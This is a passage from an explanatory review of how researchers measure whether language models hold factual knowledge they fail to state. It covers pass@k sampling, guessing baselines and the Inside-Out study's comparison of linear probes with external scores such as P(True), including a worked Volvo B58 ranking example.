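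To test the content of the reasoning traces, the researchers used another model to extract the facts stated in each one. They removed facts that only repeated the question and facts that linked the question to the correct answer or to the model's own answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash then answered again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt, and did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. It did better still in reasoning mode with the facts in place of the trace, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning.

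One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla", and with filler it named the seventh king. A list of the first nine kings led it to the right answer, Birendra. This could be recall or elimination, since the list rules out nine candidates. Some facts may also have leaked the answer, because the filter kept those that mentioned it without linking it to the question. In a stricter version that removed every mention of the answer, the list helped less but still clearly beat filler.

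False statements in a trace can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of traces containing only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 32.2% of traces with at least one false statement. Part of this difference exists because hard questions produce both more false statements and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

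### What a model can recall depends on the help it gets

Suppose a model never gives the right answer in 100 direct attempts but gives it in 20 of 100 attempts with reasoning. Researchers who count only direct answers would class the fact as unknown, and it would seem hidden if a probe found it. Yet the model can write the answer itself with more computation. Researchers who claim that a fact is hidden therefore need to state how much computation the model had when it answered. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* puts facts that a model recalls only with thinking in a separate category.

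Even a model's score "with reasoning" can vary with the prompt. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It scored 45.2% without reasoning, 60.1% with it, and 61.2% when the prompt also included "think step-by-step".

Gekhman and colleagues say that reasoning lets a model produce answers that are otherwise "effectively unreachable". But it is hard to tell an unreachable answer from an unlikely one with 100 samples, because an answer with a 1% probability on each attempt has a 37% chance of never appearing. Some of the widening gap might disappear with a larger *k*.

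Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions without reasoning, then tested them on different facts. On the Natural Questions dataset, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, however, the original model could usually reach the same facts, so training had mostly raised the probability of answers the model could already give.

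Yang and colleagues also took test questions that a model answered wrongly with greedy decoding before training, and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples taken at that point. Training fixed about 84% of the questions whose answer had appeared at least 65 times, about 52% of those whose answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6–13% of those whose answer had never appeared. They suggest that some facts in this last group were stored but deeply suppressed. Other correct answers in the group may be better guesses, based on patterns the models learned from the training questions.

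Researchers can also give the model part of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But a first token also narrows the choice. "Flor" is nearly enough to identify Florence among Italian cities, even if the model doesn't know where Dante was born. Sok and colleagues therefore call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable" and treat whether the model had stored the fact as a separate question. The models could also correct most of these errors by sampling answers with reasoning, which is better evidence of storage because the model gets no part of the answer.

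### When guessing is enough

Among the 2024 examples, the model's greedy answers for Scott McGrew's profession included "film director" and "actor". The fact still counts as weakly known because at least one of the 160 samples was "journalist". But the number of common professions is limited, so a model trained on no text about McGrew could easily produce the right one by chance in that many samples.

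Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how much pure guessing can achieve. Each relation in EntityQuestions has between 52 and 9,608 distinct training answers. The table below shows how often a guesser with no knowledge of the subject would pass, assuming every answer is equally likely to be right.

| Attempts | 52 answers, random draws (%) | 52 answers, no repeats (%) | 9,608 answers, random draws (%) |
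|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 85.7 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 9.9 |

With 52 possible answers, passing at 100 attempts is almost no evidence of knowledge. With 9,608, it is fairly strong evidence. Real answers aren't equally common, which makes guessing easier still. The baseline that Yona and colleagues propose lists the most frequent answers in the training data and gives the same *k* guesses for every question of a type. They then rescale the model's pass@k, which they call coverage:

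$$\text{normalised coverage} = \frac{\text{model's coverage} - \text{guesser's coverage}}{1 - \text{guesser's coverage}}$$

If guessing covers 80% of the questions and the model covers 90%, the normalised score is 0.5, because the model's 10-point gain over guessing is half of the 20 points that guessing misses. If the model covers only 70%, the score is −0.5.

They tested four Gemini and Gemma models on 128 questions from EntityQuestions, with 1,000 samples each. At large values of *k*, the guesser beat all four. Results varied by relation, with the guesser winning where there were few possible answers and losing where there were many. The guesser has an advantage because its *k* guesses are all different, while a model often repeats itself. A model's loss to the guesser shows that coverage at that *k* can't distinguish knowledge from guessing, not that the model knows nothing.

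Yona and colleagues also tried combining ten model samples with guesses from the list. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-70B covered 97% with 1,000 of its own samples. Ten samples and 990 guesses covered 91%, and guesses alone covered 73%, so most of the model's gain over guessing came from its first ten samples. They also read ten solutions from a much weaker model, Pythia-12B, that ended in the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine. *Large Language Monkeys* reports valid reasoning in over 90% of the correct solutions checked from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier problems. Closed-book answers usually come with no reasoning to check, so choosing relations with many possible answers, as *Thinking to Recall* does, is a better safeguard against lucky guesses.

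Grading errors also add up over many attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that taking more samples can't lower the chance that a grader accepts a wrong answer. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in 200, and its errors are independent, a model that is always wrong would pass 39% of the questions at 100 attempts. Yang and colleagues compared their grader with human judgements on 200 outputs and found no wrongly accepted answers, but a sample of that size can't exclude an error rate of 1.5%.

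### How temperature and *k* change the gap

The best temperature for pass@k depends on *k*. A low temperature helps on a single attempt if the right answer is the most likely one. With many attempts, a higher temperature helps by making the answers more varied. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their code models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Suppose every question in a test has three possible one-token answers. At a temperature of 1, a wrong answer has a probability of 0.90, the right answer 0.08, and another wrong answer 0.02. Changing the temperature and *k* gives these values of pass@k:

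| Temperature | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 56.6 | over 99.9 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 90.0 | over 99.9 |

Now suppose a probe picks the right answer to 60% of these questions. For the same model and probe, the gap depends on the sampling settings. With one sample at a temperature of 0.5, the model seems to have 59 points of hidden knowledge. With ten samples at a temperature of 1, the gap is 3 points. With ten samples at a temperature of 2, the model scores 30 points higher than the probe.

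The choice of *k* can also reverse a comparison between models. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* that a coding model trained to follow instructions beat its base version on one attempt, but the base version overtook it as *k* grew. They think the instruction-trained model's answers were less varied. If a probe worked equally well on both models, the base version would appear to have more hidden knowledge than the instruction-trained one at *k* = 1 and less at a large *k*.

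A probe is used to select one answer, whereas pass@k counts a success if any of the *k* attempts matches the answer key. Setting a fairer temperature or a larger *k* doesn't remove this difference. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by collecting one set of sampled answers and ranking them once with the probe and once by the model's output probabilities.

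## The Inside-Out definition: ranking right answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* evaluates the probe and the model's outputs on the same list of candidate answers. It defines a model as knowing a fact to the extent that a score computed from the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Because this depends on the scoring function, a model can know a fact according to one score but not another.

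### K, K* and hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues start with a fact (*s*, *r*, *o*), such as (France, capital, Paris), and assume for simplicity that only one object is right. They then define four sets:

| Set | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s, r) | All ways of asking for the object | "What is the capital of France?", "Which city is the capital of France?" |
| Ã(o) | All plausible answers: every wording of everything of the same type as the object | "Paris", "London", "The city of New York" |
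| A(o) | All wordings of the right answer | "Paris", "The city of Paris" |
| Ω(s, r, o) | All pairs of a right answer and a plausible wrong one | "Paris" with "London", "The city of Paris" with "London" |

A scoring function *S* takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a number. For one wording *q* of the question, the score is the share of pairs in which the right answer *a* gets a higher number than the wrong answer *ã*:

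$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

K is the average of *K_q* over all wordings of the question. Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If a scoring function ranks the right answer higher in five of them under one wording and four under the other, K is (5/6 + 4/6) / 2, or 0.75. K* is 1 only if K is 1, which means every pair is in the right order under every wording, so in this example K* is 0.

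Random scores give a K of about 0.5 however many candidates there are, but their chance of giving a K* of 1 falls as the list gets longer. The chance is one in five with one right answer and four wrong ones, and one in a hundred with one right answer and 99 wrong ones. A single mislabelled candidate can also change K* from 1 to 0.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of *n* facts if an internal score *T* beats every external score by more than a margin *Δ*:

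$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(f_i; T) \; > \; \max_{S \in \mathcal{E}} \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(f_i; S) \right\} + \Delta$$

External scores, the set $\mathcal{E}$, may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores may also use its intermediate computations, such as hidden states. The maximum applies to averages over the whole dataset, so the same external score has to be used for every question, even if another would work better on some of them. For *Δ*, Gekhman and colleagues require a statistically significant difference. They split the test questions into 50 groups, calculate both averages in each group and run a paired t-test at the 5% level. This reduces the risk that the difference is due to chance in the choice of questions, but a poor choice of external scores could still produce one.

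A score could in theory rank "#%" above every city, so an extended version of the definition sets *K_q* to 0 unless every plausible answer outscores every implausible string. Gekhman and colleagues expect any reasonable score to meet this condition, but answer probability probably wouldn't if the condition is taken literally. A model asked for the capital of France is likely to give "I'm not sure" a higher probability than the name of some remote village, even though the village counts as a plausible answer. The simpler version avoids this problem by comparing only plausible answers.

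### Why K stays within one question

For a single question, *K_q* equals the AUC if no right answer ties with a wrong one. The two measures differ mainly when researchers calculate the AUC on answers pooled from different questions.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show why ranking answers to the same question matters. In it, a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A confidence score gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its values match how often the answers are right, but it cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

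If half the questions are easy, 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones have the high score. A random right answer then outscores a random wrong one with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. AUC conventionally counts ties as half, which brings it to 0.95. Every pair within a question is a tie, so K is 0.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real models. They tested nine models on four sets of maths and reasoning problems. Asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict on its own answer gave the best-calibrated of the four scores they tried, but it ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of pairs from the same question. P(True) was less well calibrated but ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. Their measure is close to K, but it gives more weight to questions with many pairs, while K weights every question equally. With 30 sampled answers, a question with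 15 right ones contributes 225 pairs to their measure, and a question with one right answer contributes 29.

Pooling distorts some results more than others. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares the pooled and within-question AUC of several detectors of false answers. One detector, HARP, scores noticeably lower on TruthfulQA when only answers to the same question are compared, but its two scores are much closer on the TyDiQA-GP dataset. Methods that give every answer to a question the same score always get a within-question AUC of 50%.

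Gekhman and colleagues give another reason to rank answers to the same question. A classifier can label individual answers well by detecting that the model is uncertain, and knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one.

### Three external scores

The simplest external score is the answer probability, *P(a|q)*. The researchers place the candidate answer after the prompt, as if the model had written it, run the model over the text once, and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This works for any candidate, including one the model has never produced.

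The length-normalised form reduces the penalty on long answers by taking the *n*-th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = \sqrt[n]{P(a \mid q)}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It ranks answers in the same order as the average log-probability per token, so it can overcorrect in the same way.

Both of these scores measure how readily a model would write an answer, whereas P(True) measures how likely it is to label a given answer true. P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer as a "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). With their largest model, at 52 billion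 parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 0.5. That matters little for K, which depends only on the order of the scores. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding more examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

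In *Inside-Out* the options are "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT", with the labels A and B. The calculation ignores all other tokens and uses only the logits of the two letters:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

In the right-hand form, P(True) increases with the logit margin, *z_A* − *z_B*, so ranking answers by either one gives the same order, except where rounding creates ties. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, on scales of 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, but left these scores out because they did badly in early tests.

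### Training the probe on questions the model can answer

To get the internal score, a linear probe computes the probability that a candidate answer is correct from the model's hidden state for the question and that answer. The researchers train one probe for each layer and keep the one that does best on a separate set of questions.

What such a probe learns depends on its training pairs. Gekhman and colleagues sort the possible pairs into four cells:

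| | The model knows the answer to the question | The model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is right | A: known and right | C: unknown and right |
| The candidate is wrong | B: known and wrong | D: unknown and wrong |

One common way to build a training set is to pair each question with the correct answer from the answer key and an invented wrong answer. The model often assigns invented answers a very low probability, so the probe may learn to detect likelihood instead of correctness. Another way is to label the model's own answers as right or wrong. Most of the right answers then belong to questions the model knows (A), and most of the wrong ones to questions it doesn't (D). The probe can separate these groups by detecting whether the question is familiar, without using the answer.

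There is good evidence that the question alone can help predict whether a model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model to make this prediction about its own answers, and it reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, got useful predictions from linear probes that read the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer. Some of this success may depend little on the particular model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) notes that error rates often vary by subject area, so a probe can predict errors by recognising the subject. A probe that learned only such cues would give every answer to a question the same score, and its K would be 0.

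The evidence on likelihood is mixed. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier training sets for using random errors as false statements, such as one about zebras that fly. They replaced these with errors that were likely under the tested model, but training on them made surprisingly little difference. On the new statements, probes on one layer of Llama 2 7B averaged 74.5% accuracy after training on random errors and 76.9% after training on plausible ones.

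*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, using prompts that made false answers more likely than true ones. Two probes trained on simple true and false statements still ranked the true answers higher, with AUCs of 0.98 and 1.00. Five probes trained on other data scored between 0.40 and 0.72. So the danger is real for some training sets, but it doesn't affect every probe trained on invented errors.

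Gekhman and colleagues avoid both methods and train only on cells A and B, an approach they call knowledge-aware probing. They can't observe directly what a model knows, so they assume that it knows an answer if greedy decoding produces it. They build the training set in four steps:

1. They collect a greedy answer to each training question and keep the questions where it exactly matches the key. This answer becomes the right candidate.
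2. They sample 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, which makes errors more common.
3. Another language model grades the samples, and the researchers drop any question that has no wrong answer.
4. They pick one of the wrong answers at random as the wrong candidate.

The final training set has 2,000 questions, 500 for each of four relations, and none of them appears in the test set. For marriages, the researchers also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. If Ann and Bob are married, the answer to "Who is Ann married to?" gives away the answer to "Who is Bob married to?". A probe trained on half as many questions was almost as good.

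Each question has one right and one wrong answer, so familiarity with the question no longer helps to predict the label. Likelihood still might, because the right answer is always the model's own greedy answer and the wrong one comes from high-temperature sampling, so the right one will usually be more probable. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the other training methods would have done worse on their data. Balanced pairs may also fail to separate the truth from the model's own judgement of it. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, fitted directions in the hidden states to one right and one wrong answer per question, and found that they followed the model's judgement when it conflicted with the truth.

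### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

If the probe had learned only likelihood, it would rank answers much as *P(a|q)* does, but in one of Gekhman and colleagues' examples it ranks them differently. They asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The candidates are two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones.

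| Candidate | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The next table shows whether the right answer scores higher in each pair. Where both probabilities are about 0, the order is based on the unrounded scores.

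| Pair | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo over BMW | no | no | no | yes |
| Volvo over BMW Group | yes | no | no | yes |
| Volvo over BMW engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo over Stellantis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses over BMW | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses over BMW Group | no | no | tie | yes |
| Volvo Buses over BMW engines | no | no | yes | yes |
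| Volvo Buses over Stellantis | no | no | yes | yes |
| K | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Length normalisation makes the ranking worse here by reversing a single pair. The scores are consistent with "Volvo" being two tokens long and "BMW Group" three. The square root of 0.012 is 0.110, and the cube root of 0.0015 is 0.114, so "BMW Group" ranks slightly higher even though the model is about eight times less likely to write it.

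P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. K requires the right answer to score strictly higher, so the tie counts as a failure. If the tie got half credit, as is conventional for AUC, P(True) would get 5.5/8, or about 0.69. The strict rule can penalise P(True) more than the probe when many answers score close to 1, where rounding easily turns small differences into ties. The tie doesn't affect K*, because P(True) already fails it by ranking "Volvo" below "BMW".

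The probe has a K* of 1 even though it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, slightly more than the 6.5% it gives "BMW Group". With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would reject all six candidates, while P(True) would accept two right answers and two wrong ones.

The result also depends on which answers are on the list. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, so the researchers added it by hand from the answer key. Without it, only four pairs remain. The answer probability ranks three of them correctly, the other two external scores rank two each, and the probe still ranks all four. The answer probability then replaces P(True) as the best external score, and the probe's lead shrinks from 0.375 to 0.25. Gekhman and colleagues point out that if the list had only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would rank the two answers the same way.

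K also gives each wording equal weight. Three of the four wrong answers mention BMW, so six of the eight pairs test whether Volvo scores higher than some form of BMW.

### One probe against every possible external score

The definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat the best of all external scores, and nobody can try them all. Gekhman and colleagues compare one probe with three external scores. Let *I* be the probe's average K and *E* the best external average they found, and let *I*ₘₐₓ and *E*ₘₐₓ be the highest values that any internal or external score could reach. The error in the measured gap is then

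$$(I - E) - (I_{\max} - E_{\max}) = (E_{\max} - E) - (I_{\max} - I)$$

Neither bracket on the right can be negative, so overlooking a better external score makes the measured gap too large, and overlooking a better probe makes it too small. Suppose the probe reaches 0.80 and the best external score tried reaches 0.60, a gap of 0.20. If the true maxima are 0.85 and 0.75, the real gap is 0.10. If they are 0.95 and 0.62, it is 0.33.

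Gekhman and colleagues are right that a single internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, since a better probe could only strengthen the case. But a better external score could overturn it. In the example, an external score of 0.82 would mean that this probe demonstrates no hidden knowledge. The claim therefore depends most on how hard the researchers looked for good external scores. They trained the probe on 2,000 questions and chose its layer with a separate set, but did no training for the external scores. They also did not optimise the question prompt, and say that a carefully written one might perform significantly better.

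Kadavath and colleagues had already described a promising alternative, in which they showed the model five of its own sampled answers to a question before asking whether a particular answer was correct. This significantly improved the model's judgements on all their short-answer tasks. Their main measure mixes calibration with ranking, so it is unclear how much the method would raise K, which depends only on ranking.

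Another option is to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. In the Volvo example, giving both Volvo answers their combined probability, and doing the same for "BMW" and "BMW Group", would raise K for the answer probability from 3/8 to 4/8. P(True) would still have a higher K.

The best external score may also vary by task. P(True) did best in the comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions and found that the share of samples that agreed with one another correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31) than P(True) did (0.19). These estimates are very uncertain with so few questions, and they compare answers across questions rather than answers to the same question.

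Some evidence suggests that P(True) is a strong alternative to a probe. Villuri and colleagues found that, in a logic task, the logit margin between YES and NO recovers most of a probe's advantage over the written answer. The two-option P(True) in *Inside-Out* ranks answers by the same kind of margin, but uses only one prompt wording.

The probe's score is a lower bound on internal knowledge only if the probe hasn't learned useful patterns from its training answers. Control tasks and random networks test for this. The external maximum is taken over "all external scores", which, taken literally, includes every function of the token probabilities, and some of those functions would rank the test answers correctly by coincidence. Choosing the best one by its test score would amount to training on the test facts, which Gekhman and colleagues forbid for any score with trained parameters.

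As with usable information, the comparison needs a limited family of functions on each side. A close match for the linear probe would be a linear classifier trained on the same 2,000 questions, with either the model's token probabilities or the three external scores as input.

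## The Inside-Out results and the choices that move them

Gekhman and colleagues applied their definition to three open models tuned to follow instructions: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best external score's K. This figure compares averages of the same measure, while the 40% that Li and colleagues reported came from accuracies on two different tasks. The size of the gap still depends on which questions, candidate answers and scores the researchers chose.

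### A thousand answers per question

The questions come from EntityQuestions and cover the same four relations as *Thinking to Recall*: spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The answers are hard to guess, and each question has a single clear answer, which makes grading easier. After cleaning, Gekhman and colleagues had 1,770 test questions for Llama, 1,683 for Mistral and 1,735 for Gemma.

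For every question, the researchers collect one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. The distinct answers form the candidate list. If the answer key's wording is missing from the list, as it is for 64% of questions on average, they add it by hand. The lists are long, and the published counts imply well over 200 distinct answers per question about marriages.

Another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was right by following fixed steps, such as checking that the answer names a person and then comparing that person with the one in the answer key. To check these judgments, the researchers labelled 1,080 of them by hand, half acceptances and half rejections, leaving out answers that matched the key exactly. After weighting the results to match the full dataset, they estimated that 91% to 100% of accepted answers were right, depending on the relation. Exact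 matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the right answers.

A check of 540 of the judge's rejections found no mistakes, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of one in 1,000. The judge rejected 311,324 answers to the marriage questions, so at that rate it would have missed about 310 right answers, compared with roughly 3,400 that it correctly accepted. Random labelling errors would usually make the gap look smaller, because they lower a good ranking's score more than a poor one's.

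### The probe leads in all twelve settings

Inside-Out tests three models on four relations, which gives twelve settings. In all twelve, the probe had a higher average K than any external score, and every difference was statistically significant. The probe also scored higher on K*, the stricter measure. P(True) was the best external score in every setting.

| Model | Samples per question | Probe's average lead in K over the best external score (%) |
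|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 200 | 12.5 |

Gekhman and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B in a smaller experiment, which the 40% average excludes. Qwen's gap is close to that of Llama, which is a quarter of its size, so these results don't show whether larger models have less hidden knowledge. The hidden states of the leading commercial models aren't public, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* studies models such as GPT-5 only through their answers.

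The differences between models may reflect how well P(True) works on each model as much as which facts each one stores. A model that answers the "CORRECT or INCORRECT" question badly will appear to have more hidden knowledge, even if it stores no more facts than the others. Llama's gap is small because P(True) works well on it. Its probe leads the other two external scores by considerably more. The prompts also differed, because Gemma doesn't accept a system prompt (a separate instruction placed before the user's message) and the researchers wrote another version of the question prompt for it.

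### Right answers that never appeared

On average, all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. This is lower than the 64% above because a model sometimes gives a correct answer that is worded differently from the answer key, as Gemma did when it wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

Gekhman and colleagues report that for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the key's answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never wrote it. They call this an extreme case of hidden knowledge. They later report that 7.2% of the questions met three conditions: none of the 1,000 samples was right, the key's answer had a probability below 0.01, and K* was 1.

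Inside-Out doesn't explain why one figure is 9% and the other is 7.2%. The probability condition should account for very little of the difference, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 has only a 0.004% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. More likely, the 9% counts every question where the answer key's exact wording never appeared, including cases like the Volvo one, while the 7.2% counts only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording.

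Either figure is far above chance. With one right answer among more than 200 candidates, a random ranking would put it first less than 0.5% of the time. The probe ranked it first in about 13% of the questions where no sampled answer was right (7.2 out of 56). A preference for likely answers can't explain this result. In the probe's training data, the right answer was always the model's greedy answer, so a probe that had learned to detect likelihood would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom.

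These cases don't show that the model cannot produce the answer. After a thousand misses, the chance of producing it on each attempt could still be as high as about 0.3%. The researchers also used a single, unoptimised prompt, and the models answered without reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* later found that reasoning helps other models produce answers that they fail to give directly in 100 attempts, so some of the missing answers here might appear with a different prompt or more computation.

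### Choosing one answer from the list

If the probe ranks answers well, it should also help a model choose among its own samples. Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of choosing, with these results:

| How the answer is chosen | Llama (%) | Mistral (%) | Gemma (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
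| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the key's answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with the probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 points (12% in relative terms) and on choosing by answer probability by 1.4 points. The comparison leaves out P(True), the external method with the highest K, so it is unclear whether the probe chooses answers better than the best external method.

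Adding the missing answers raises accuracy by another 8.3 points, which supports the explanation above for the 9% and 7.2% figures. If the model had sampled no correct answer in any of the 9% of cases, adding the key's answer would have turned all of them from failures into successes, a gain of about 9 points. If both figures cover the same questions, the smaller gain suggests that in some of these cases the probe had already chosen a correct answer worded differently from the key's.

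Gekhman and colleagues are probably too optimistic in interpreting the extra 8.3 points as accuracy that is out of reach only because models fail to generate the answers. They added one right answer that the model had never sampled, but no wrong answers that it had never sampled. A sampling method broad enough to produce the missing right answers would also produce many new wrong ones, and the probe might rank some of those first. Adding a few never-sampled wrong answers, such as the spouses of other people in the dataset, would show how much of the gain remains.

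An even larger share of the lost accuracy comes from questions where the model wrote a right answer but the probe preferred a wrong one. A perfect choice among the samples would score 20.6 points higher than the probe. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model guessed some of these right answers.

Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains the least from using the probe to select answers, with or without the added answers. Part of the reason is that K depends on how all the right and wrong answers are ordered, while selection depends only on the top answer. Suppose a list has two right and three wrong answers, which makes six right-wrong pairs. The ranking right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right orders three of the pairs correctly and has a right answer at the top. The ranking wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong orders four correctly but has a wrong answer at the top.

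An appendix to the study links the two measures with a formula. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and the right answer wins each comparison independently with probability K, the chance that the top-ranked of *n* samples is right is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \left[1 - \left(1 - K^{\,n-i}\right)^i\right]$$

Here *i* is the number of right samples, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of them outscores all the wrong ones. With one right answer, nine wrong ones and a K of 0.9, the bracket is 0.9⁹, or 39%. With 200 wrong answers, it falls below one in a billion. The probe ranks the added answer first in about 13% of cases, so the comparisons are far from independent. The probe ranks answers almost perfectly on some questions and much worse on others, which an average K doesn't show.

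### How the candidate list affects the gap

Adding the key's answer by hand puts answer probability at a disadvantage, because the model never wrote this answer in 1,000 tries but wrote nearly every wrong answer on the list at least once. The addition lowered the average K* for answer probability in seven of the twelve settings and raised it in none. Gekhman and colleagues expected this, since the added answer would have to be more probable than every wrong one to raise K*. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage, because it can give a high score to an answer the model would hardly ever write. The 40% gap is measured against P(True), so the added answers' effect on the gap is uncertain.

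Leaving them out would cause a bigger problem, because more than half of the questions would have no correct candidate and therefore no pairs to compare. The study could examine only facts that the models can already produce, which excludes the knowledge most likely to be hidden.

For comparison, the researchers also scored the sampled answers alone, setting K and K* to 0 for questions where no sampled answer was right. These zeros shrink the absolute gap between the probe and an external score but leave the relative gap unchanged. Suppose the probe averages 0.70 and an external score averages 0.50 on the 44% of questions with a right sample. With zeros for the rest, the averages become 0.31 and 0.22. The difference falls from 0.20 to 0.09, but the probe's average is still 40% higher.

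The zeros also make the added answers look more useful than they are. Even with random scoring, K would rise from 0 to about 0.5 on a question that gains its first right candidate. Of the cases where the addition raised K for answer probability, 97% were questions of this kind. An increase in K* is much better evidence, because random scoring would rarely put the new answer first. The 40% gap doesn't depend on the zeros, since the main results use lists that include the key's answer.

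Taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples probably widens the gap. The model finds these errors plausible, so they score well on answer probability and perhaps on P(True). The probe also has an advantage because it learned from the same kind of error. If the wrong answers were drawn at random from all companies or all people, every score would probably rank most pairs correctly, leaving little room for a difference. Gekhman and colleagues chose sampled errors for this reason, which is sensible for finding out what a model can distinguish. The measured gap therefore describes difficult comparisons and would be smaller for easier ones.

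K gives each wording equal weight, so "BMW", with a probability of 0.76, counts as much as an answer that appeared once in 1,000 samples. In a list of 200 candidates, most pairs therefore involve wrong answers that the model rarely gives.

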